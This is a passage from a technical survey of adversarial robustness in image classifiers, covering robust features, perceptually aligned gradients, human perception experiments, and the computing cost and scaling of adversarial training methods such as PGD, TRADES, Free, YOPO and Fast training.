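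The drawback is that both networks must process every picture. For CIFAR-10, this takes about 151 billion arithmetic operations per picture, compared with 121 billion for the robust network alone and 30 billion for the ordinary one. The number of stored weights rises from 267 million to almost 500 million.

Rounding the ordinary network's output masks its gradient, so Bai and colleagues gave the attack gradients from a smooth substitute. The substitute also partly bypassed the transformation of the robust network's scores, which lowered measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.97% to 41.80%. Square Attack found 12 vulnerable pictures that the gradient attacks had missed without the bypass, but none that they had missed with it. This makes gradient masking less likely, though Bai and colleagues were testing their own design.

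## Whether robust models use the features people use

In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, a robust classifier has to give up thousands of weak clues and rely on a single strong one. If photographs work the same way, adversarial training should leave a network with the clues that survive small changes to the pixels. People barely notice such changes, so these may also be the clues that people use. Many papers therefore describe robust networks as aligned with human vision, but they use the word for four different properties:

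- The gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels traces the object, where an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise.
- The network's internal features look meaningful when someone visualises them.
- A picture and its attacked version produce similar internal features.
- The network sorts pictures into the same categories as people do, including pictures unlike those in its training set.

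A network can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, if a network produced the same internal features for every picture, no attack could change those features, but the network could not tell a cat from a dog.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. For two categories with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define two properties:

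```
useful:          average of  y · f(x)  is above 0
robustly useful: average of  [ min over δ in S of  y · f(x + δ) ]  is above 0
```

A non-robust feature helps classify clean pictures but not attacked ones. In the linear classifier, the pixel that was slightly lighter in cats than in dogs is non-robust because an attacker could reverse the difference within the budget. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that this is why adversarial examples exist.

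To test the idea, they built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly the features a robust network uses. They trained a network adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and changed it in 1,000 small steps so that the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the training picture. They gave the changed picture the training picture's label. Features that the robust network did not use still came from the random picture, so they were unrelated to the label.

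Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures without any attacks. As a control, they did the same with pictures rebuilt from the features of an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy on the original test pictures.

| Training | Training pictures | Clean | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
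| Ordinary | Rebuilt from a robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary | Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, changing the pictures alone therefore produced a good part of the robustness. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the pictures did not just encode the weights of one network. The robust accuracies come from tests with PGD attacks of up to 2,500 steps and one other attack, run a year before AutoAttack appeared.

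The other experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues attacked each training picture with a budget of 0.5 until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. In one version they chose the new labels at random, and in the other they used the next category on the list, so all cats became "deer". They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on clean pictures with correct labels.

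| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine animal categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random, with matching attacks | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted by one category, with matching attacks | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A network trained on the shifted labels would call every test cat a deer and score close to zero if it had learned what people see in the pictures. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from patterns that the attack added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of the right category.

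This also helps explain the 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that attacks transfer between networks. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted set, the designs that learned most from it were also the ones the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran raised objections. Goh showed that some robust features leak into the randomly labelled set, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy of a network trained on it. Leakage cannot explain the result with shifted labels, because there the robust features point to the wrong answer. Nakkiran built adversarial examples without using non-robust features, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, so non-robust features are one cause of the weakness but perhaps not the only one.

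No people took part in either experiment, and the perturbation budget determines which features count as robust. The results therefore show that adversarial training removes features people cannot see, but not whether the remaining features are the ones people use.

### Reading and editing a robust network's features

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at the remaining features directly. They call the outputs of the last internal layer the network's representation of a picture. In one test, they took two unrelated pictures and adjusted the pixels of one until its representation matched that of the other. The adjusted picture looked almost unchanged when they used an ordinary network, but came to look like the other picture when they used a robust one.

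The robust network's representation came close to the target only after changes to the image much larger than the ℓ2 budget used in training. Matching also worked for images from categories the network had never seen, so the features are not specific to the training categories.

Engstrom and colleagues then altered images to increase one feature at a time, starting from noise or a photograph. With an ordinary network, this mostly produced patterns that people could not interpret. With the robust network, a given feature produced the same recognisable thing, such as stripes or red limbs, from any starting image. They could add stripes to a photograph and leave the rest recognisable by stopping as soon as the chosen feature exceeded all the others. Earlier methods got clearer pictures from ordinary networks by adding assumptions about what natural images look like, which makes it hard to tell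 how much of the picture comes from the network.

Engstrom and colleagues explain this by treating the perturbation budget as an assumption about human vision. People do not react to small ℓ2 changes, so a network trained to ignore them is more like people in that respect. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for meaningful features consists mostly of pictures that readers judge by eye. A recognisable feature can also affect the network's decisions differently from a person's.

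### Features that work better on new tasks

Accuracy on new tasks is a more measurable test of the features. Transfer learning means adapting a network trained on a large dataset to another task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ordinary and robust ImageNet networks to 12 tasks and measured clean accuracy. They either trained only a new last layer on the existing features or retrained all the weights.

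| New task | New last layer, ordinary / robust | All weights retrained, ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% / 95.5% | 97.7% / 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% / 81.2% | 86.2% / 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% / 44.2% | 86.2% / 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% / 69.3% | 88.6% / 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% / 92.1% | 97.1% / 96.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% / 73.6% | 86.6% / 87.3% |

The robust networks transferred better even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. In one comparison, a robust network with 66.1% ImageNet accuracy reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary one with 77.3% reached 97.5%. Among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy still transferred better. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy each help, although adversarial training increases robustness while reducing accuracy.

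The advantage is large only when the existing features stay fixed, and the average gain falls from 5.2 points to 0.8 when all the weights are retrained. Each robust figure is also the best result across several perturbation budgets, so getting these gains requires trying several networks. The best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other tasks.

Image resolution probably explains much of this. CIFAR pictures must be enlarged about sevenfold in each direction for an ImageNet network, so they contain no fine detail that a robust network could fail to use. When Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures for all 12 tasks to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the best budgets for the other tasks were similar to those for the CIFAR tasks.

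Features that transfer better are not necessarily more like the ones people use. Salman and colleagues also tested networks trained to ignore texture, which pushes them towards the shapes people rely on. These networks transferred less well than the adversarially trained ones on every task compared. Whether robustness itself carries over to a new task depends on the dataset.

### Why robustness might align the gradients

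Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that the gradients of robust networks trace the objects in a picture. Researchers now call these perceptually aligned gradients, and often use the same term for a related effect, in which following a robust network's gradient towards "dog" turns a picture into something that looks like a dog. Following an ordinary network's gradient produces a grainy version of the original. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect under randomized smoothing, so adversarial training is not the only way to get it.

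Ilyas and colleagues give one explanation, using a model with two bell-shaped clouds of data. Suppose two independent features are centred on 1 and 0.2 for cats and on −1 and −0.2 for dogs, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The best classifier weights each feature by its centre divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 20. Its gradient therefore points almost entirely along the small, precise second feature, at 76° to the line from the average dog to the average cat.

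Ilyas and colleagues prove that training with a small ℓ2 budget replaces each variance v with a larger one:

```
v_robust = v/2 + 1/λ + √( v/λ + v²/4 )
```

Here λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 4, the variances become 1.46 and 0.31, the weights 0.69 and 0.66, and the angle 32°. The classifier is now less sensitive to the small feature, and its gradient points closer to the direction that turns a typical dog into a typical cat. The general theorem covers only the worst-placed pair of centres, so the improvement is not guaranteed for every pair.

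Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that is closer to photographs. Natural pictures occupy only a thin surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change can keep a picture on this surface, as when a cat's head turns slightly, or move it off, as random speckles do. They call a network off-manifold robust if its output reacts much less to changes off the surface than to changes in general.

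For very small random noise u, this property is the same as having a gradient that lies along the surface. If g is the gradient, the output changes by about g · u, and the average square of that change is σ²‖g‖², where σ² is the variance of the noise. For the part of the noise that points off the surface, it is σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the corresponding part of the gradient. The ratio is therefore

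```
reaction to off-surface noise / reaction to all noise = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²
```

If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and length 1 off it, a tenth of the network's response to noise comes from changes that leave the surface.

This does not yet explain why adversarial training should produce such a network, since the attack may push a picture in any direction. Srinivas and colleagues point to the other half of the training objective, which requires the network to tell real pictures apart. To do that, the network must stay sensitive along the surface, whereas sensitivity in other directions only helps the attacker. They also prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier follows only the parts of the picture that carry information about the category, such as the cat and not the sofa behind it. This no longer separates the object from its background when the background helps to identify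 the category, as it often does in datasets with many categories.

Their experiments with adversarial training and other methods support the link, but more robustness is not always better. They distinguish weak robustness, excessive robustness, and a middle range where a model's gradients behave like those of the ideal classifier. They find that the range a model falls in affects both its gradient alignment and its accuracy.

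### Whether aligned gradients make a network robust

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the link in the other direction. They trained networks on unaltered pictures only, but added a penalty for gradients that point the wrong way:

```
loss = L(x, y) + λ · sum over categories t of [ 1 − cos( g_t(x), target_t(x) ) ]
```

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty, and g_t is the gradient of the network's output for category t. The target is a direction that should make the picture look more like that category. The simplest version points from the picture to the most similar training picture in category t, and a more careful one comes from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The cosine compares only directions, so shrinking the gradients, which other researchers had already linked to robustness, does not reduce the penalty.

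The resulting networks were much more robust than ordinary ones and sometimes comparable to adversarially trained ones. They did better than adversarially trained networks when training pictures were scarce and when the networks were vision transformers trained from scratch. Adding the penalty to PGD training or TRADES raised robustness by up to 5.25%. This is good evidence that robustness and aligned gradients each promote the other, although Ganz and colleagues had to judge by eye whether the gradients were aligned, because no accepted measure existed.

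*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) turns the link into a quick test of robustness. The test extracts edge maps from a picture and its gradient and measures how well they match. It needs one gradient per picture and, in the paper's main comparison, ten unlabelled pictures per model. Across 38 image classifiers and vision-language models, compared within groups of similar models, it put 83.7% of pairs in the same order as an attack-based test, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement dropped substantially when the researchers shuffled the positions of the gradient values without changing the values. Because the test puts about one pair in six in the wrong order, it suits a first screening of many models but cannot replace AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues say that a general theory linking the match to robustness is still missing.

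Other researchers use robust gradients as a tool. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a classifier adversarially so that its gradients can steer an image generator. It cites a 2021 proof that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered at will without affecting its loss or accuracy, so a picture of such a gradient is poor evidence of what the classifier relies on. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) looks for a realistic change to a picture that would alter another classifier's answer, using robust networks to measure distances between pictures.

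### Changing what people see

If a robust network reacts to the same changes as people, an attack on the network should also work on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with 119 online participants. They altered pictures with attacks on ordinary or robust ResNet-50 networks, within an ℓ2 budget of up to 30. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal categories.

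Attacks on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at the full budget. When the attacks were made on a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target category within the same budget had no such effect. Attacks that started from other photographs, or from pure noise, worked about as well, and showing the picture for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

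An ℓ2 budget of 30 is ten times the one used in training. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values, it shifts each by about 20 brightness levels, which people could often see. The budget is still less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, and random noise of the same size doesn't change people's answers. The perturbations computed with the robust network followed the few directions in which a moderate change gives a picture new content.

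Fooling people still took about twice as large a change as fooling a second robust network that had played no part in the attack. Networks trained with a training budget of 1 matched people less well, and attacks on those trained with a budget of 10 were less efficient. This fits the middle range that Srinivas and colleagues describe.

Networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget, which lead most robustness rankings, were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen category than networks trained with an ℓ2 budget. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that some robust networks share important sensitivities with people, but weaker evidence that the models at the top of RobustBench do.

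### The pictures a network accepts with confidence

An attack that starts from a photograph explores only a small part of the space of possible pictures. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all pictures that a network assigns to a category with a probability above 90%. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the category. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes that threshold.

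They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' main axes, the participation ratio is

```
participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)
```

If the variance is split equally among ten directions, the ratio is 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

| Set of CIFAR-10 pictures | Participation ratio, out of 3,072 |
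|---|---|
| Confidently accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 |
| Confidently accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 |
| Real photographs of one category | about 10 |

The ratio fell as robust accuracy rose across 18 networks. The same happened on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. Most of the samples looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced recognisable animals, and only in the categories with the lowest ratios. A network with 71% robust accuracy, for example, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer with ratios between 80 and 140.

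Salvatore and colleagues argue that these huge sets cause adversarial examples. If the set that a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog must lie close to it. They illustrate this with a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that matters only when d is large. In their simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 when d reaches 3,072.

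The remaining gap looks less important under the same formula than it does in the table. The formula gives 470 for d = 250 and 510 for d = 10, so a set with 250 dimensions would be nearly as far away as one with 10. The number of dimensions alone therefore does not explain why attacks still defeat the best model on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures.

The sampling method also affects the ratios. Every sample begins as noise that varies in all 3,072 directions. If a slight change raises the network's confidence to 90%, the sample is still mostly noise and the ratio stays near its maximum. The ratio therefore partly measures how much the search had to change the noise, which is itself a form of robustness. Its correlation with robust accuracy is thus not independent evidence of a cause. The 90% threshold is also harder to reach for robust networks, which typically assign 60% to 70% confidence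 to CIFAR-10 test pictures they classify correctly, while ordinary networks assign 95% or more.

People also confidently recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with visible noise, so the set of images they would call cats is larger than the ratio of 10 implies. But no person would call the noise samples cats, and robust networks classify many of them as cats with high confidence. Adversarial training makes this failure rarer but is far from eliminating it.

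### Pictures built to make robust models disagree

The noise samples show that networks accept pictures that people would reject. Reznik and colleagues tested which category people choose when two robust models disagree about a picture that does seem to show something. They used the four robust ImageNet models described earlier, from ResNet-101 to Swin-L. For each pair of models, they searched the output of an image generator for pictures that one model confidently put in category A and the other in category B, such as "lion" and "race car". They collected three pictures for each combination of the six model pairs and 56 ordered category pairs, or 1,008 in total.

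Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture. Each model agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures built to target it. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the models matched their answer about 50% of the time.

These results sound worse than they are, because the experiment's design fixes the average score. Each picture targets two models that give opposite answers, and the participant must choose one of those answers, so every choice agrees with exactly one of the two models. Each model appears equally often, so the four scores must average 50%, as they do. Two models that each agreed with people on 99% of all pictures, but made different mistakes, would also score about 50% on the pictures where they disagree.

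The design allowed a single model to stand out. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's predictions, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%, and the others' scores fell. With people's actual choices, no model came close to that score, so none of the four is much nearer to human judgement than the others on these pictures. The experiment also shows that all four models make confident mistakes on pictures people agree about. It doesn't measure how common these mistakes are, because the search deliberately looked for them.

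Scores on pictures built to target other models do not have this built-in average. The four models agreed with people on 64.6% to 72.0% of these pictures. Another 17 robust models from RobustBench, which played no part in choosing the pictures, averaged 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. That 14-point gap is the more informative result, but it was measured on pictures selected because robust models disagree on them, and other models with similar training probably find many of the same pictures difficult. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

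All 21 models were adversarially trained, so the study cannot show whether the training brought them closer to people. An earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Reznik and colleagues cite, suggests that it does. When an ordinary network and a robust one disagreed about a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one.

Reznik and colleagues consider their results compatible with Gaziv's, because a network can share some of people's sensitivities and still draw its category boundaries elsewhere. Adversarial training directly shapes how the network treats only those pictures within the budget of a training photograph, and most of the pictures the generator produced are further away.

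Among the 17 additional models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. With so few models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the comparison could have missed a moderate one. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a model ranked higher on RobustBench to judge images more as people do. Anyone who needs a classifier to err only where people would err has to compare its answers with people's.

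## The computing cost and ways to cut it

Most of the computing in adversarial training goes into the inner attack, which runs every batch through the network several times before each weight update. Counting these passes gives a good estimate of how much computing a training recipe will need.

### What one update costs

The unit of work here is one forward pass on one picture. In each layer, the backward pass carries the gradient back towards the pixels and also computes the gradient for the layer's own weights. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass. Ordinary training does all three, so an update takes 3 units per picture. An attack step doesn't need the gradient for the weights, so it takes 2 units, and PGD training with K attack steps per update takes 2K + 3 units per picture.

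TRADES takes more computation because it compares the clean and attacked versions of each picture. Before the attack, it runs the clean picture through the network once, which takes 1 unit. After the attack, it runs both versions forwards and backwards, which takes 6 units. Ten attack steps take another 20, so the total is 27 units, or nine times the computation of ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues got the same figure with an automatic operation counter and by hand, and they note that reusing the first clean pass would save a unit.

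| Training | Attack | Update | Total | Compared with ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One-step attack | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 times |
| Three-step PGD, as on ImageNet | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 times |
| Three-step TRADES | 7 | 6 | 13 | 4.3 times |
| Seven-step PGD | 14 | 3 | 17 | 5.7 times |
| Ten-step PGD | 20 | 3 | 23 | 7.7 times |
| Ten-step TRADES | 21 | 6 | 27 | 9 times |

Real programs can be slower than this count predicts. In timings by Wong and colleagues, an epoch of seven-step PGD took eight times as long as an epoch with one full forward and backward pass per picture, rather than the predicted 5.7 times. One would expect a factor of eight if the program also computed the weight gradients at every attack step and then discarded them. In that case, computing only the pixel gradients at those steps would save almost a third of the work without changing the result.

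The attack takes up most of the computation in adversarial training, so changes to other parts of training have little effect on the total. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) extracts features from an image generator at every update, which lengthens training by only about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on ImageNet. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes methods that train only a small set of added weights in a large transformer. These methods save memory, but the attack still runs through the whole network, so ten-step PGD would take about 22 units instead of 23.

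### How size and data multiply the bill

The total bill is the cost per picture times the number of pictures, counting repeats. For the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, it follows a simple formula:

```
operations ≈ 7822 · N · D
```

N is the number of weights and D is the number of pictures seen. The formula was within 1% of the true count in more than 9,000 measurements. Its constant is larger than the 6 usually used for language models. Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine in the difference, and most of the rest arises because a convolutional layer applies each weight at many positions in the picture, about 145 on average here.

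Doubling both the size of the network and the amount of training data quadruples the computing required. The record CIFAR-10 model has 366 million weights and processed 500 million pictures in training, which took 1.4 × 10^21 operations. The 79-million-weight model from the same paper needed roughly 2 × 10^20 operations and scored 2.1 points lower, so the larger model used about seven times the computing to gain those 2.1 points.

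Stalder and colleagues' smallest robust network, with 6 million weights, took about 7 hours to train on four graphics cards. Their largest, with 178 million weights, took about 20 days on eight.

### Free and YOPO training

In 2019, two groups tried to get more out of each pass through the network. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) used the backward pass that ordinary training already performs. Extending this pass one layer further, to the pixels, takes almost no extra computation and produces the gradient that an attack needs.

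"Adversarial Training for Free!" describes a program that trains on the same batch m times in a row. After each pass, the program updates the weights and moves the perturbation by a step as large as the perturbation budget, then clips the result to that budget. It goes through the dataset only 1/m as many times, which keeps the total work constant. It starts each new batch with the perturbation left over from the previous one.

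With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The network classified 46.3% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, slightly more than the PGD-trained network's 45.5%. On ImageNet, the method needed two days on four graphics cards, while earlier projects had used 53 and 128 cards.

Free training saves computation but lowers clean accuracy. Raising m, the number of times each batch is repeated, from 2 to 8 increased robust accuracy from 33.4% to 46.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 86.0%. At m = 10, both were lower than at m = 8. Repeating batches also hurts networks trained without any attack, so robustness explains only part of the loss. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, still uses free training as a lower-compute substitute for PGD training.

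*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation needed for the attack steps. The pixels affect the loss only through the output of the first layer, so the method, YOPO, makes one full forward and backward pass and stores the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. It holds this gradient fixed while it takes n attack steps that involve only the first layer. It repeats this m times, then updates the weights once using the sum of the weight gradients from all the full passes.

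With m = 5 and n = 3, each picture gets 15 attack steps for about five full passes. Those passes take around 15 units of computation, compared with 23 for ten-step PGD. This saving is too small to explain the fourfold to fivefold speed-up that Zhang and colleagues report. Much of the speed-up probably comes from needing fewer epochs, since every full pass contributes to the weight update.

*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) explains that the stored gradient goes out of date as the picture changes, so the attack follows only an approximate direction. With n = 1, YOPO is almost the same as Free training, except that Free training updates the weights after every pass instead of once per batch. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, YOPO took about two thirds of the computing time of the official Free program. Shafahi and colleagues replied that Free training matched YOPO's robustness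 of 48.0% when both used the same network and batch size.

### Fast training

Wong and colleagues' Fast training takes a single attack step from a random start. Each update takes 5 units, more than one pass of Free training, but the method needs far fewer epochs. Wong and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ran the older programs on their own hardware for comparison.

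| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original program | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original program | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| Seven-step PGD, faster settings | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, faster settings | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| Fast, faster settings | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Fast training was almost 800 times quicker than the original PGD program, but the single-step attack accounted for less than a factor of three. The rest came from a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once over a short run. These changes all speed up PGD training too, so they are worth trying on a slow PGD program before weakening the attack.

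Fast training uses a weaker attack than PGD training, and in longer runs it produces less robust networks. The best Fast network took 12 minutes to train and was 4.6 percentage points less robust than a PGD-trained network that took 69 minutes. The gap grows with the perturbation budget. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy of 22.2% for Fast training and 30.7% for ten-step PGD. Fast training also risks catastrophic overfitting.

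On ImageNet, Fast training took 12 hours on four GPUs, compared with 52 hours for Free training. The two were equally robust to perturbations of up to 2/255, but Fast training had lower clean accuracy, at 60.9% compared with 64.4%.

When Fast training works, it produces real robustness. Wong and colleagues used formal verification to compute the exact robustness of two small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% for the network trained with a single attack step and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD.

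RobustBench lists all three cheap methods with their AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Fast | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| YOPO | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.20% | 44.83% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |

Free training scores 2.6 points lower than PGD on the same network, and YOPO scores 0.8 points higher. The Fast score comes from a network with about a quarter as many weights, so it is weak evidence of how the method ranks against the other two. The PGD score is also a weak baseline, since PGD training with early stopping, on a network twice as wide, scores 53.42% on the same list.

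*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack with a forward pass that needs more computation, followed by a single gradient computation for the weights. An MNIST epoch took 12.7 seconds, about as long as PGD training with 2.8 steps. That is 8.7 times faster than PGD training with the 40 steps usual on MNIST. The method would save little on ImageNet, where recipes often use two or three steps, and single-step methods still need less computation.

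### How far more computing can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether computing alone could solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 and 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures from seven versions of image generators. They measured picture quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of artificial and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. It ranged from 1.65 for the best pictures to 35.5 for the worst. The networks saw almost every picture only once, so the results show what each new picture adds.

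They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test pictures:

```
loss = 6.69 / N^0.24  +  9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23  +  0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16
```

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of pictures grows. The third depends on neither, and only better pictures reduce it. The formula also predicted the results on two sets of pictures that were not used to fit it.

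For a network the size of the record model, trained on 500 million pictures with an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the loss are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. By the conversion Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total of 0.70 corresponds to about 74% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Most of that loss comes from the third term, which more computing cannot reduce. With unlimited computing, accuracy would level off at about 84% for pictures of this quality and about 90% for perfect pictures.

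Progress towards the limit is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures, so halving both takes more than 350 times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect data, which would keep 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 running for about 3,000 years.

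The largest run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, so the estimate of 10^30 is four billion times beyond the data. A second formula, which fits low-quality pictures better, has a limit nearer 87%. Both formulas describe one family of networks trained with one method on one dataset, and a better method could have a higher limit or reach it sooner. These estimates are a good reason not to expect scale alone to solve the problem, but the exact figures deserve little confidence.

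The formula is more dependable within the range of the experiments, where Bartoldson and colleagues used it to match the previous record with 20% fewer operations. It also shows that a network half the ideal size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more training. That tradeoff is usually worthwhile for a classifier that will process many pictures, because the smaller network needs half as much computation for each one.

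### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

A limit below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked pictures no longer have a right answer. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures that their record-setting model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

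An attacked picture counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were invalid. Most of these showed nothing clear. In the other 39%, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, so the attack had in effect turned the picture into one of a different animal or vehicle. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

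The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked pictures on average. If they were also right on all 7,371 pictures that the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, very close to the limit in the formula.

The match is less striking than it looks. People were about 25 points more accurate on the originals, so they also misread roughly one in nine of those. Small, blurry pictures therefore explain about 3 of the 9.5 points that people lost, and the attack explains the rest. The attacks also targeted the model, not the people, and a different model would have led to a different set of spoiled pictures. The figure of 727 is only a rough estimate, because the study had three participants, all from the research team. The study still makes a convincing case that a perfect score on this test is neither possible nor desirable.

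### Attacking only some of the pictures

If the attack takes up most of the computation, attacking fewer pictures should reduce the total. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack a quarter of each batch and train on the rest unaltered. When choosing which pictures to attack, their main version favours those with a small margin, meaning the correct category's score is close to the highest score among the wrong ones.

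By the count above, this should take about 10 units instead of 23, but the measured saving was much smaller. Training on CIFAR-10 took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, a cut of 22%, although the paper calls the saving nearly twofold. Choosing the pictures evidently takes up much of the time saved.

Robust accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 38.0% when every picture was attacked, but the 40-step PGD attack used to measure it seems to have been weak. An ordinary network kept 11.6% accuracy under that attack, whereas a 20-step attack by Mądry and colleagues had left a similar network with 0.8%. The paper's results include no AutoAttack scores.

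Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) retested margin-based selection in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. On CIFAR-10, it took 100 minutes, compared with 19 for full PGD training, and was 4 points less robust.

Their own method looks for pictures around which the network's output is unstable. It runs each picture and a randomly altered copy through the network, divides the change in the scores by the change in the pixels, and attacks the 20% of the batch with the highest ratios. They report that this cut training time by 14% on CIFAR-10, 56% on CIFAR-100 and 50% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

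The first two figures are inconsistent. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images at the same size, and the network was the same, so training should take about the same time on both. The selective method took 16 minutes on each, but full PGD training took 19 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 37 on CIFAR-100. The two baselines therefore probably ran under different conditions, and the true saving could be near either figure.

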